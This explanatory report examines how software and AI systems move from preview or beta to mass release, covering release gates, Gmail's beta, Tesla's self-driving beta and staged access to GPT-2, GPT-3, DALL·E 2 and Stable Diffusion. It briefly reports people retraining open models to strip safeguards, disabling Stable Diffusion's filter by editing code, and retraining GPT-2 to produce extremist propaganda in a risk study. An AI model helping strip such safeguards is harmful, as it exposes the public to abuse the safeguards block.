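# Research previews that became mass products: how AI systems were released and who reviewed them

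## Previews, betas and release decisions

A research preview is a trial release that a company offers to users for learning and feedback, with no promise that the product is finished. Several of the most widely used AI systems first reached the public as research previews or under an older label such as "beta". The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released as a free demo in November 2022. The labels come from ordinary software, where a faulty early version mostly wastes some of its testers' time. AI systems can do other kinds of harm, and some have gone from trial to mass audience within weeks. By then the company has already made the most important decision, which is whether to release the system at all.

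### Models, products and weights

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, which also lets it answer questions, translate and write computer code. A chatbot is a product that lets people talk to a language model. An image generator turns a written description into a picture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, counts language models and image generators as general-purpose AI, which learns patterns from data and can do many tasks. During training, algorithms adjust the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its small processing units. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An API (application programming interface) lets other people's software send requests to a model and receive its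 answers while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

A model and a product are different things, and a review can cover one without the other. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, a chatbot that combines a language model, at first GPT-3.5, with a content filter. When a company puts a model it has already reviewed into a new product, somebody has to decide whether the product needs its own review.

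### The release ladder

The names "alpha" and "beta" go back to IBM. From at least the 1950s, a new IBM product had to pass two tests by the company's own staff, an "A" test before it was announced and a "B" test before it was sent to be manufactured. In a modern beta, by contrast, outsiders do the testing, and the label is mainly a warning to them.

The usual ladder now has four rungs.

| Rung | Who gets in | What users can expect | What reviewers inside the company can infer |
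|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test (often "alpha") | Staff | Usually nothing, since outsiders may not know of it | The design can still change, and few outsiders are exposed |
| Closed beta | Invited outsiders | The product may break, change or never appear | The company knows who the users are and can end the test |
| Open beta or public preview | Anyone, or anyone who signs up | Few or no guarantees of reliability or support | Only that the product is unfinished; the audience may be very large |
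| General availability | All customers | A stable product with support | The company has made promises that a withdrawal would break |

Companies use these terms somewhat differently. At Google Cloud, Google's cloud computing business, an alpha is already a test with invited customers. Its alphas and betas each last about six months on average, and usually neither comes with a service guarantee or an obligation to provide technical support. Google Cloud intends its previews only for test environments unless it states otherwise. In *And then there were two* (2020), Google Cloud cut its four launch stages to two, preview and general availability. GitHub (2024), the code-sharing platform, also reduced its number of terms, and the main difference between its private and public previews is whether it announces them publicly. In Anthropic's *Features overview*, a guide for programmers who use the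 company's Claude models, "research preview" qualifies "beta" and can mark narrower availability or added constraints. A feature may enter at any stage and skip others.

A user learns from all of these labels how far to rely on the product. IBM uses its release levels to describe maturity, stability and support. Google Cloud's 2020 announcement listed production-worthiness, supportability, polish and price, and neither list includes harm to people.

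Reviewers inside a company are in a more awkward position, because the word "preview" suggests a small, short and easily reversed release, which nobody has promised. GitHub's public previews may be open to everyone, and an average stage of six months sets no deadline for any particular product. A reviewer who approves a light check because the release is "only a preview" is relying on a forecast about its audience that may be wrong.

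Even internal use, the earliest stage of release, needs some care with AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first. Outsiders know far less about how companies decide on such use than about how they decide on public releases.

### What makes a release gate

A release gate is a review that a system must pass before release, run by people who can stop or delay the launch. You can find out whether a company has one by asking who must agree to a launch, on what evidence, and whether they can actually stop it.

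Who must agree to a release is partly a moral question. Gipiškis and colleagues describe safety engineering as a loop in which engineers identify what could go wrong, estimate the risks and add safeguards, and then someone judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the engineers repeat the process or don't release the product. Gipiškis and colleagues think judging acceptability is arguably the hardest step for general-purpose AI. It mixes technical and moral questions, and they argue that under the European Union's AI Act neither the safety team nor its managers should settle the moral part alone. Older industries have often given that judgement to someone outside the company. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

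A reviewer's evidence may include test scores, reports from red-teaming (people deliberately trying to make the system misbehave) or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to release in a particular setting. Ziosi and colleagues are wary of relying on safety cases because the method was developed around mature technology, cannot rule out risks that nobody has thought of, and may create a false sense of safety. Tests have a related weakness. Results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in real use, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evaluation gap. This gap is a reason for caution, but also the best argument for previews. If some faults appear only in real use, a company has to let outsiders use the system to find them. OpenAI bases its policy of iterative deployment on this reasoning, releasing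 successive systems to the public and using what it learns to make the next one safer. The argument works best when the early audience is small enough for the company to learn from its mistakes without causing much harm.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from aviation, nuclear power and finance. A safety framework sets out which capabilities a company tests for and what must be in place before it releases a model. Ten companies scored 50% or more for having a protocol for go or no-go decisions, the strongest part of their decision-making, but it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven scored 10% or less on challenge functions, meaning people whose job includes pushing back against management. OpenAI was among the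 top scorers there, with an advisory group that reviews risks and makes recommendations, but its leadership may decide without the group, so the group cannot block a release.

These scores measure written commitments, so a company with a thin document might still run a strict review, or the other way round. Outsiders can seldom check how strict a review was. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) says that developers rarely if ever share how they reach release decisions.

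### Which releases a company can undo

Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) replaced the usual choice between "open" and "closed" with a range of six options. Her examples show how developers first released each system. The last column of the table shows what each option means for a company that changes its mind.

| Option | What outsiders get | Example | Can the company undo it? |
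|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher | There is nothing to undo |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens in steps | OpenAI's GPT-2 | It can cancel the next step; earlier steps depend on the form of access |
| Hosted | Use through a website or app | Midjourney, ChatGPT | Yes, by closing the service or an account |
| API | Use through other software | OpenAI's GPT-3 | Yes, by cutting off access |
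| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT-175B | No |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM | No |

The important distinction is between offering a model through an API and letting people download its weights. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, limit their requests and block a user at any time. Once the company releases the weights, it can't control the copies people have downloaded. Removing the files from a hosting site slows new downloads, but existing copies keep working. People can also remove the safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have retrained thousands of text models specifically to disable them.

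Restricting downloads to approved people gives limited protection because they can pass the files on. A staged release can also fail partway, as when the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its hosted release. These risks don't settle the case against open weights. Solaiman recognizes that open weights also allow outside research and independent audits, and provide some check on the power of a few rich companies. She argues that every option has drawbacks. With an irreversible release, one drawback is that reviewers have only one chance to catch problems beforehand.

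A preview release is also only partly reversible. Closing the service prevents further use, but it does not undo what people have already done on its advice or retract the pictures they have shared. A company with a popular product and a competitor close behind also has strong reasons to keep it running, even if the terms of service allow the company to withdraw it.

A model can be available without being easy to use, which is the main subject of a 2025 paper by Solaiman and colleagues. They estimate that running the largest version of Meta's openly downloadable Llama 3.1 required at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors. Using a chat window requires only a phone and no technical skill. So a model can be available to programmers for some time and reach the general public only when someone adds a simple interface. Adding one is a small move or no move at all on Solaiman's range, but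 it can increase the number of users more than any other step in the release.

### A worked example on scale

If one conversation in 100,000 does serious harm, the company should expect about one serious case a day at 100,000 conversations a day. If use grows to 100 million conversations a day, it should expect about 1,000 serious cases a day from the same model.

A test before launch would probably have missed the problem. If conversations are independent, the chance that *m* of them all pass without serious harm is (1 − 1/100,000)^*m*. That chance is 99% for 1,000 test conversations and about 90% for 10,000. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000, the company would need roughly 300,000 conversations with no serious cases. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that typical test sets contain hundreds to thousands of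 queries, while models in public use receive billions a day. A small beta with no serious cases is therefore weak evidence that the mass product will be safe.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, looked for a way around this. They estimated the probability *p* that each test query would produce a bad answer, rather than recording only whether it did. This probability may be tiny but is seldom zero. They converted each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), and fitted a straight line through the ten highest scores. The highest scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they could extend the line to a much larger number. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast fell within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. That is useful, but an error of a factor of ten could mean 1,000 serious cases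 a day instead of 100. The method also assumes that later users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did.

The figure of 1,000 cases a day is based on a constant rate, but the rate could easily rise as the audience grows. Solaiman and colleagues observe that wider reach brings in more people with bad intentions. It also brings in people who write in other languages, and Ziosi and colleagues report that language models tend to be less safe in languages with little training data.

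A product's benefits grow with its audience too, so a rate of harm that is acceptable for a small group seems acceptable for a large one if the harms are mild and well understood. This argument is much less convincing where a single case could be a catastrophe, or where the company has measured the rate only in a small trial. It also leaves out the people who have to respond, who may be able to investigate one serious complaint a day but not a thousand.

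### Three layers of governance

Review inside the company comes first. Its reviewers are closest to the evidence, but they work for the people who want to launch. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central oversight process that checks, before release, whether teams have dealt with the risks appropriately. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) adds that the company has since strengthened its pre-release reviews.

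The board of directors oversees the people who make release decisions and can in principle overrule them, if it hears about a launch in time. Stelling and colleagues found that the board had a role in risk oversight at only three of the twelve companies: OpenAI, the South Korean internet company Naver and, to a lesser degree, Anthropic. OpenAI's framework allows its board to reverse management decisions. At most of the companies, the chief executive kept wide discretion over whether to launch.

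Outside the company, regulators and courts enforce the law, often after the launch. Under the AI Act, developers of the general-purpose models that pose the widest risks have legal duties. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish such a framework, which must also cover internal use, and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. It is also sometimes unclear what counts as a release. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply only to models that a company puts on the market, and Google's preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 raised a similar question about the company's voluntary promises.

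## Gmail and Tesla's driving software: betas with millions of users

Google labeled its email service, Gmail, a "beta" for more than five years, and by the end tens of millions of people were using it. Tesla used the same label for about three and a half years on software that steers cars through city streets. Neither company needed outside permission to launch, but the authorities had very different powers over the two products afterwards.

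### Gmail, 2004 to 2009

On 1 April 2004 Google announced that it was testing "a preview release of Gmail", in a press release that ScienceBlog's *Google to launch 1G email service* (2004) reprinted. Each user got one gigabyte of storage, which Fortune (2024) puts at 250 to 500 times the usual amount. The offer looked so generous that readers told the Associated Press, the news agency, that it had fallen for an April Fool's joke.

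At first people could join Gmail only by invitation. Google opened it to everyone in 2007, once it had enough data centres, according to Legaltech News. This was a staged release, but between stages Google seems to have checked only whether it had room for more mail, which was not what people objected to about Gmail.

Google planned to earn money from Gmail through advertising. Its software scanned each incoming message for keywords and showed matching advertisements. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Google's New Email Service, Gmail, Under Fire for Privacy Concerns* (2004), a timeline of the dispute, notes that users could not opt out. Google's terms also allowed messages to stay on its systems indefinitely, even after a user deleted the account.

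Five days after the launch, 31 privacy and consumer organisations and individual campaigners asked Google to suspend the service. Their open letter, reproduced in full in Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Organizations Urge Google to Suspend Gmail* (2004), objected to the scanning, the unlimited storage and the precedent for other companies and governments. Google had told early critics that a computer, not a person, would read the mail. The campaigners replied that a computer, with its far larger memory, could be just as invasive. They also rejected the comparison with spam filters, because Google was inserting other companies' advertisements, not removing harmful messages.

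That last distinction seems a little weak, because the scanning is much the same in both cases. The letter is more convincing on what might happen to the data later. Google had said it did not intend to combine information from its different businesses, such as email and search, but it had not promised this in its privacy policy. The campaigners wanted a written promise and fixed dates for deleting data.

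Several of them then went to the authorities. On 19 April the British group Privacy International complained to data protection officials in 16 countries, most of them in Europe. EDRi's *Privacy International complaint about GMail* reports that one reason for the complaint was the likelihood of unexpected future changes to the system. Any beta is likely to change in this way, which suggests that a product's unfinished state can be a reason to investigate it early.

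California State Senator Liz Figueroa proposed requiring email providers to get consent from both sender and recipient before scanning a message for advertising. The requirement was added to a bill, SB 1822, on 20 April and removed by 3 May. Google had opposed it and became neutral on the bill once it was gone, a company spokesman said in CRN's *Calif. Senate OKs E-Mail Scanning Limits*. The weaker bill would have allowed scanning for advertisements but, as Digital Lifestyles' *California Approves “Anti-GMail” Bill* (2004) explains, barred providers from keeping the resulting data, sharing it or showing it to a person. Providers would also have had to delete a subscriber's mail permanently on request. The state senate passed the bill by 25 votes to 8 on 27 May. Open States' *SB 1822* (2004) shows that the Assembly, the lower house, then amended the bill twice more and sent it back in November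 without further action, so it never became law.

Campaigners also turned to existing law. On 3 May three of the groups wrote to California's attorney general, Bill Lockyer, about the state's wiretapping statute. They said it required the consent of everyone in a conversation, which people writing to a Gmail address had not given. If the groups were right, Gmail's users could face penalties too. McCullagh (2004), in *EPIC steps up anti-Google campaign with "wiretapping" allegation*, found privacy lawyers sceptical. Lockyer replied in June that he was concerned about users and the people writing to them, but did not have enough information to say whether Gmail broke any California law, and that his office would keep monitoring the service.

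Gmail had tens of millions of users in 2009, according to International Business Times' *Gmail and other Google apps finally leave 'beta' after 5 years*, and reached a billion monthly users in 2016, according to Business Insider.

### Why Google dropped the label

Google removed the word "beta" from Gmail on 7 July 2009. Gmail's product director announced the change in a joking blog post, *Gmail leaves beta, launches "Back to Beta" Labs feature* (Coleman, 2009). The post listed dozens of improvements that might have ended the beta earlier, from video chat to support for 53 languages, but no test that Gmail had passed. Users who missed the label could switch it back on in their settings.

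Google conceded that it dropped Gmail's beta label because the label was deterring companies from paying $50 per user for its office software, which included Gmail, according to the Associated Press' *Gmail drops 'beta' label to woo business customers* (2009). Yet the office package had always come with a service guarantee and round-the-clock support, as *Google Apps Finally Exits Beta* (2009) notes, so some customers had been getting the promises of general availability on a product that Google still called a beta.

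Google's staff disagreed about what "beta" had meant. In *Google Apps Gets Serious, Drops Beta Tag* (Torrens, 2009), a spokesman said Google had a "unique definition" of beta, which amounted to products meeting very high internal standards. The Next Web quoted Matt Glotzbach, a director of product management, as saying that the company had not had consistent policies or definitions for it. It's hard to see how both could be right. If Glotzbach was right, people outside Google could not have learned anything about Gmail's quality from the label, and perhaps people inside couldn't either.

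The beta label lowered expectations while the service was free and gave Google an easy excuse for constant changes. It had no obvious effect on Google's legal position. Lockyer's stated reason for holding back was a lack of information, and he did not suggest that a service under test should get more leeway. The label also could not warn people who hadn't signed up for Gmail, and the wiretapping complaint was largely about them.

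### Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta

Tesla began sending Full Self-Driving Beta to a small group of car owners in October 2020. Despite the name, the software is a "Level 2" system on the industry's 0-to-5 scale of driving automation. The car can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must watch it constantly, step in when necessary and take responsibility for what it does.

From the autumn of 2021 Tesla used a driving score to decide which other owners could join. It calculated the score, out of 100, from habits their cars recorded, such as hard braking and following too closely. Tesla admitted drivers with perfect scores first and then gradually lowered the minimum score. In November 2022 it removed the requirement and offered the beta to everyone in North America who had bought the software.

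It made sense for Tesla to start with careful drivers, since the software depended on them to catch its mistakes. But the safety score Tesla used to select them didn't measure whether the software was ready. It mostly measured how well they drove by hand, which is a different skill from staying alert while the software drives. A good record among the most careful owners was also poor evidence of how safe the software would be with other owners, whom Tesla admitted next.

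### The recall of February 2023

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so Tesla did not need government approval before it released the beta. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, can act later if vehicles have a safety defect.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) gives the company's account of the recall. On 25 January 2023 NHTSA raised concerns about the software's behaviour in four situations and asked Tesla to file a recall notice. The cars could enter junctions late in a yellow light, stop too briefly at stop signs, respond badly to changes in the speed limit, and drive straight on from turn-only lanes. After several meetings Tesla agreed on 7 February to a voluntary recall, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It knew of no injuries or deaths from these faults. It had found 18 warranty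 claims that might be related, although the earliest dated from May 2019, before the beta existed.

The recall covered 362,758 cars, which was every car with the software installed or pending installation. Fortune (2023) reported that regulators had pressured Tesla into the recall, though it was nominally voluntary. *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla's letter to owners, had to state that the company had decided a safety defect existed, even though Tesla disputed the regulator's analysis in another document.

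Tesla made the repair with a free over-the-air software update, so nobody had to visit a garage. According to *Full self-driving software may cause crash* (2023), a copy of NHTSA's recall data, 96.5% of the cars received it. The update was aimed at only four listed situations. The beta continued, and Tesla did not have to show that it was safe enough as a whole for public roads, as a release gate would have required.

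### Investigations after the name change

In the spring of 2024 Tesla replaced "Beta" with "Supervised" in the name of its driving software. The new label better describes what the driver has to do, but NHTSA has since treated both versions as one system in its investigations.

The older of NHTSA's two main investigations concerns poor visibility. The software relies entirely on cameras, which glare, fog or dust can blind, and it is supposed to detect this and warn the driver. NHTSA opened the case in October 2024 and moved it to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage, in March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla began work on an improvement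 in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting that crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The true number of crashes may be higher, because limits in Tesla's data kept the company from identifying them consistently.

The upgraded case covers 3.2 million cars, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. An engineering analysis typically comes before a possible recall, as Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) explains. NHTSA was still collecting evidence in July 2026. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it asks Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which seems relevant because Tesla began removing radar from its system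 in 2021.

The other main investigation is about breaking traffic laws. When NHTSA opened it in October 2025, it covered about 2.9 million cars and had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most described cars running red lights or moving into oncoming lanes, and several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. By December, EVMagz put the total at 80, including 62 driver complaints. These are allegations, and drivers may have a reason to blame the car for their own violations. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) includes 11 reports of cars going straight on from turn-only lanes or turning from lanes meant for going straight. Going straight on from turn-only lanes was also on the 2023 recall list, so either the update did not fully fix it or a later version brought it back. Tesla asked for more time to gather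 its data, and NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for one of its questions to 13 April.

NHTSA also investigates individual crashes. In June 2026 it began investigating one in Katy, Texas, in which a Tesla reportedly using driver assistance hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reports nearly 50 such special investigations of Teslas since 2016.

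Tesla now also runs robotaxis with no driver supervising them. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that they speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes in an estimated fleet of 1,000 vehicles. According to Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026), the agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate.

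### Who could demand a fix

NHTSA could act against Tesla's beta because the agency's powers apply to vehicles in use, whatever the maker calls the software. It can demand internal documents, and since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. Four of those reports led to its investigation of how Tesla's software performs in poor visibility. When Lockyer was asked to act on Gmail, he had a letter from campaigners and, by his own account, too little information to reach a view.

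The European officials who received Privacy International's complaints about Gmail could in principle have stopped the scanning in their own countries. The European data protection directive required national authorities to have real powers of intervention, such as banning a company from processing personal data. In California, someone would have had to prove a breach of the wiretapping statute or persuade the legislature to pass a new law. No American agency was responsible for examining email services and telling their owners to fix them.

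Such an agency might not have settled the argument over Gmail. A car that runs a red light is malfunctioning, and Tesla had no reason to defend that behaviour. Gmail's scanning worked as Google intended, so a regulator would have had to decide whether the intended product was acceptable, a harder and more political question.

Even a regulator with strong powers can be slow. The recall came more than two years after the first drivers got Full Self-Driving Beta, and by then a small trial had grown to hundreds of thousands of cars. The software also keeps changing during an investigation. Tesla announced in April 2025 that it had solved the problem of glare, but almost a year later NHTSA still did not know which cars had the update.

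## Staged access to GPT-2 and to image generators

In 2019, OpenAI widened access in steps to GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt for several paragraphs. It did this mainly to try to find out whether the model was safe for more people, whereas Google and Tesla had other main reasons for widening their betas in steps. Over the next three years, OpenAI also limited early access to GPT-3 and to its image generator, DALL·E 2. In all three cases, it ran the checks itself and decided when to drop them.

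### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a small version, with 124 million parameters (roughly, weights). The full model had 1.5 billion. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the lab's own account of the release, lists the misuses the lab feared, such as fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. VentureBeat reported that two OpenAI researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, said at the time that they were not highly confident people would use the model more for good than for harm.

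A version with 355 million parameters followed in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Larger models tend to write more coherently, so OpenAI hoped to learn from each size before releasing the next. It seems to have worked out this plan as it went. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), the lab at first only withheld the full model, then adopted the term "staged release" in May. Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI could not withdraw one after releasing it.

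Between releases, OpenAI monitored how people used the published versions and gave four outside institutions access to the larger ones. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's writing. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied how extremists might use the model, the University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could detect its output. Partners signed a non-commercial agreement to use the model, received a secure interface for generating text, or both. Solaiman and colleagues describe extensive negotiations over these arrangements and note that every extra partner made a leak or hack more likely.

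### What OpenAI and its partners found

At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain gave GPT-2 the opening of a real *New York Times* article and had it write the rest. They generated 20 versions with each model size, picked the three or four most readable, and asked people whether the stories were credible. About 66% found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible. For the two larger models the figure was about 75%, statistically similar to the result for the real article.

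Picking the best outputs by hand makes a model look better than it is, so Kreps and McCain repeated the study with automatic selection and many more samples. OpenAI reported in November that the three models, from smallest to largest, scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 in the repeat study. Some readers noticed factual errors but explained them away because the story sounded plausible.

OpenAI took the small gap between the two largest models as a reason to release the largest. That was reasonable, since people could already download the 774-million-parameter version and the full model added little to it. But the larger gap, between 355 million and 774 million, hadn't prevented the August release, even though OpenAI said when announcing it that the research on readers had made it generally more cautious about releasing language models. A lab that compares each model only with the previous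 one can end up releasing a far more persuasive model through small steps that don't look alarming.

The Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2 on four sets of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist) and found that it learned each ideology fairly quickly and could produce consistent propaganda. This showed that people could misuse the model, but OpenAI justified releasing it partly by saying that the company had not seen anyone do so.

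OpenAI's staff looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical understanding, but no code for doing it and no large-scale misuse. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the release had prompted the talk, which had declined by mid-May. They acknowledged that governments and skilled criminals don't usually plan on public forums, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. The lack of visible misuse over nine months was therefore decent evidence only about amateurs.

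The results on detection were less reassuring. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time about both human and machine posts, and a website has 100,000 posts, 1,000 of them written by a machine. The detector would catch 950 of the machine's posts and wrongly flag 4,950 human ones, so about five in six flags would be mistakes. OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in real use would probably need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. In November it conceded that its detector was not accurate enough to use alone, and published it with the model.

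OpenAI also tested GPT-2 for bias and found, for example, that it associated the word "criminal" with men and "God" with Christianity. The two largest versions did not differ significantly in gender, race or religious bias. The lab recommended how people should use the model and described these biases in a model card, a public document on how a developer tested a model and what it found.

OpenAI had no clear rule for when to halt the release, so it is hard to tell what result would have stopped it. In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan to publish the full model. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that they had found it difficult to weigh harms against benefits before publication, and they called for proper frameworks for such decisions.

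### Was the delay worth it?

Many researchers thought OpenAI should have published the full model at once. Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, argued in a 2019 open appeal to the lab in The Gradient that secrecy makes sense for some dangerous technologies but not others. People who know about Photoshop are slower to trust a strange photograph, whereas knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from them. On this view, the best defence against machine-written propaganda is for everyone to know how good it has become, and releasing the model spreads that knowledge faster than publishing a research paper.

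Zhang also argued, less convincingly, that GPT-2's writing was too incoherent to be dangerous. According to a correction to the article, Zhang had linked to the wrong samples, and the right ones came much closer to OpenAI's hand-picked stories. The Cornell results also suggest that readers forgive a good deal of incoherence. But Zhang allowed for a short delay with a fixed end date, so the dispute was partly about how long to wait and whether to commit to an end date.

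A more practical objection was that others could build the same thing. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, told VentureBeat that withholding the model would hurt students and academics with few resources while doing little to stop malicious groups from copying it. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published their own version of the full-size model before OpenAI released the original. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that the delay had held back work on countermeasures more than replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for spotting their own output.

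By November other developers had released even larger language models, so waiting longer probably did little to keep such models from the public. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

Some people valued the staged release more as a trial of the method than for the delay itself. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staging wasn't very useful because GPT-2 was too easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and research group that OpenAI belonged to, called it a useful experiment. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said the field would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one. I think this is the best argument for the staged release, though it depends on later developers following the example.

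Staging also let OpenAI choose who got early access, so partners who wanted access to the next model had a reason to soften their criticism of the current one. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early users instead, so that auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access.

OpenAI's four steps controlled the size of the model but not how easy it was to use. In the spring of 2019 a programmer named Adam King built Talk to Transformer, a simple web page where anyone could type a prompt for the published versions. Solaiman and colleagues warned that easy interfaces like this could let unskilled people misuse a model, and that it was hard to predict when this would happen.

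### GPT-3: a review of each customer

In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, only through an API, so this time it could revoke users' access. Developers first had to join a waiting list, and those who built a product then needed OpenAI's approval before launching it.

Applicants for the waiting list described their background and reasons for wanting access. Educative's *Accessing the OpenAI API* says that the list soon held tens of thousands of people, and that OpenAI admitted them in batches and monitored what they did. The second check, a pre-launch review, was closer to a release gate. On the review form, OpenAI told developers to expect an approval, a request for more information or a refusal, typically within two business days.

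Use of GPT-3 grew quickly under these rules. By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using it, and it was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). If those applications accounted for all of the output, each averaged about 15 million words a day. Reviewers could judge a product's purpose but could read almost none of the text it would produce.

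OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list on 18 November 2021 and said its progress with safeguards had made this possible. The safeguards included a free content filter, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 more broadly available to developers* (2021) noted that the company could still review applications before launch and watch for misuse. The review lasted until 1 March 2023, when chief executive Sam Altman announced its removal in a post that Gizmodo (2023) reproduced, and a mostly automated system replaced it. OpenAI had itself released ChatGPT three months earlier.

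OpenAI justified the change by saying that it had approved the overwhelming majority of applications, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps*. This could mean that the review was unnecessary, that it had deterred people with bad ideas, or that reviewers were approving too much. The approval rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right. It would help to know what the rejected applications were and how often approved ones later caused trouble.

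### DALL·E 2: from 200 testers to open sign-up

In April 2022, OpenAI opened DALL·E 2, which turns written descriptions into pictures, to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. It called this a research preview. Less than six months later, DALL·E 2 had 1.5 million users, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022).

| Step in 2022 | Who could use it |
|---|---|
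| April: research preview | 200 artists, researchers and trusted users |
| From May: wider preview | Up to 1,000 new users a week |
| July: paid beta | More than 1 million people from the waiting list |
| September: open sign-up | Anyone in a supported country; over 1.5 million users making more than 2 million images a day |

The early restrictions dealt mainly with deception and abuse. OpenAI had removed explicit sexual and violent pictures from the training data, and its rules banned users from generating such pictures. It also asked the first users not to share realistic pictures of faces.

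In May OpenAI gave figures to support expansion. Users had made over 3 million images, and its systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of those that users downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations. At those rates, 2 million images a day would produce up to 300 confirmed violations. This estimate is rough because the figures exclude images that users neither downloaded nor shared publicly, as well as violations that the systems failed to flag.

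OpenAI relaxed the rules on faces in two steps. Around the end of June, it let users share realistic faces after adding filters that rejected uploaded photographs of faces and attempts to depict public figures. In September, it let users upload and edit photographs of people, provided they had consent. It cited requests from users and improvements to its filters, but gave no error rate. OpenAI kept its ban on violent images and said it had made the filters that enforced it more robust before opening sign-up to everyone.

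This staged release was more useful than GPT-2's in one respect, because OpenAI could change the filters for every user at once and restore a rule if relaxing it worked badly.

### Stable Diffusion: twelve days

Stability AI, a company based in London, allowed much less time for testing. In August 2022 it let testers use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers before it published the weights. The weights leaked after 12 days. The official release came on 22 August, so the test would have been short even without the leak. Solaiman observes that serious research on a system's social effects usually takes weeks, months or even years.

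Stable Diffusion could run on a good home computer. It came with a filter that blocked images it classed as sexual, but users could switch the filter off by editing the code. The licence banned harmful uses, but Stability AI could not see what people did on their own machines. When the company later filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2, users who disliked the change could keep using the older versions.

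Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a public list of nearly 6 billion links to captioned images on the web, compiled by the German non-profit LAION. In December 2023, 16 months after the model's release, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 3,226 entries in the list were suspected links to child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations had confirmed many of them. LAION withdrew the list and published a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links removed.

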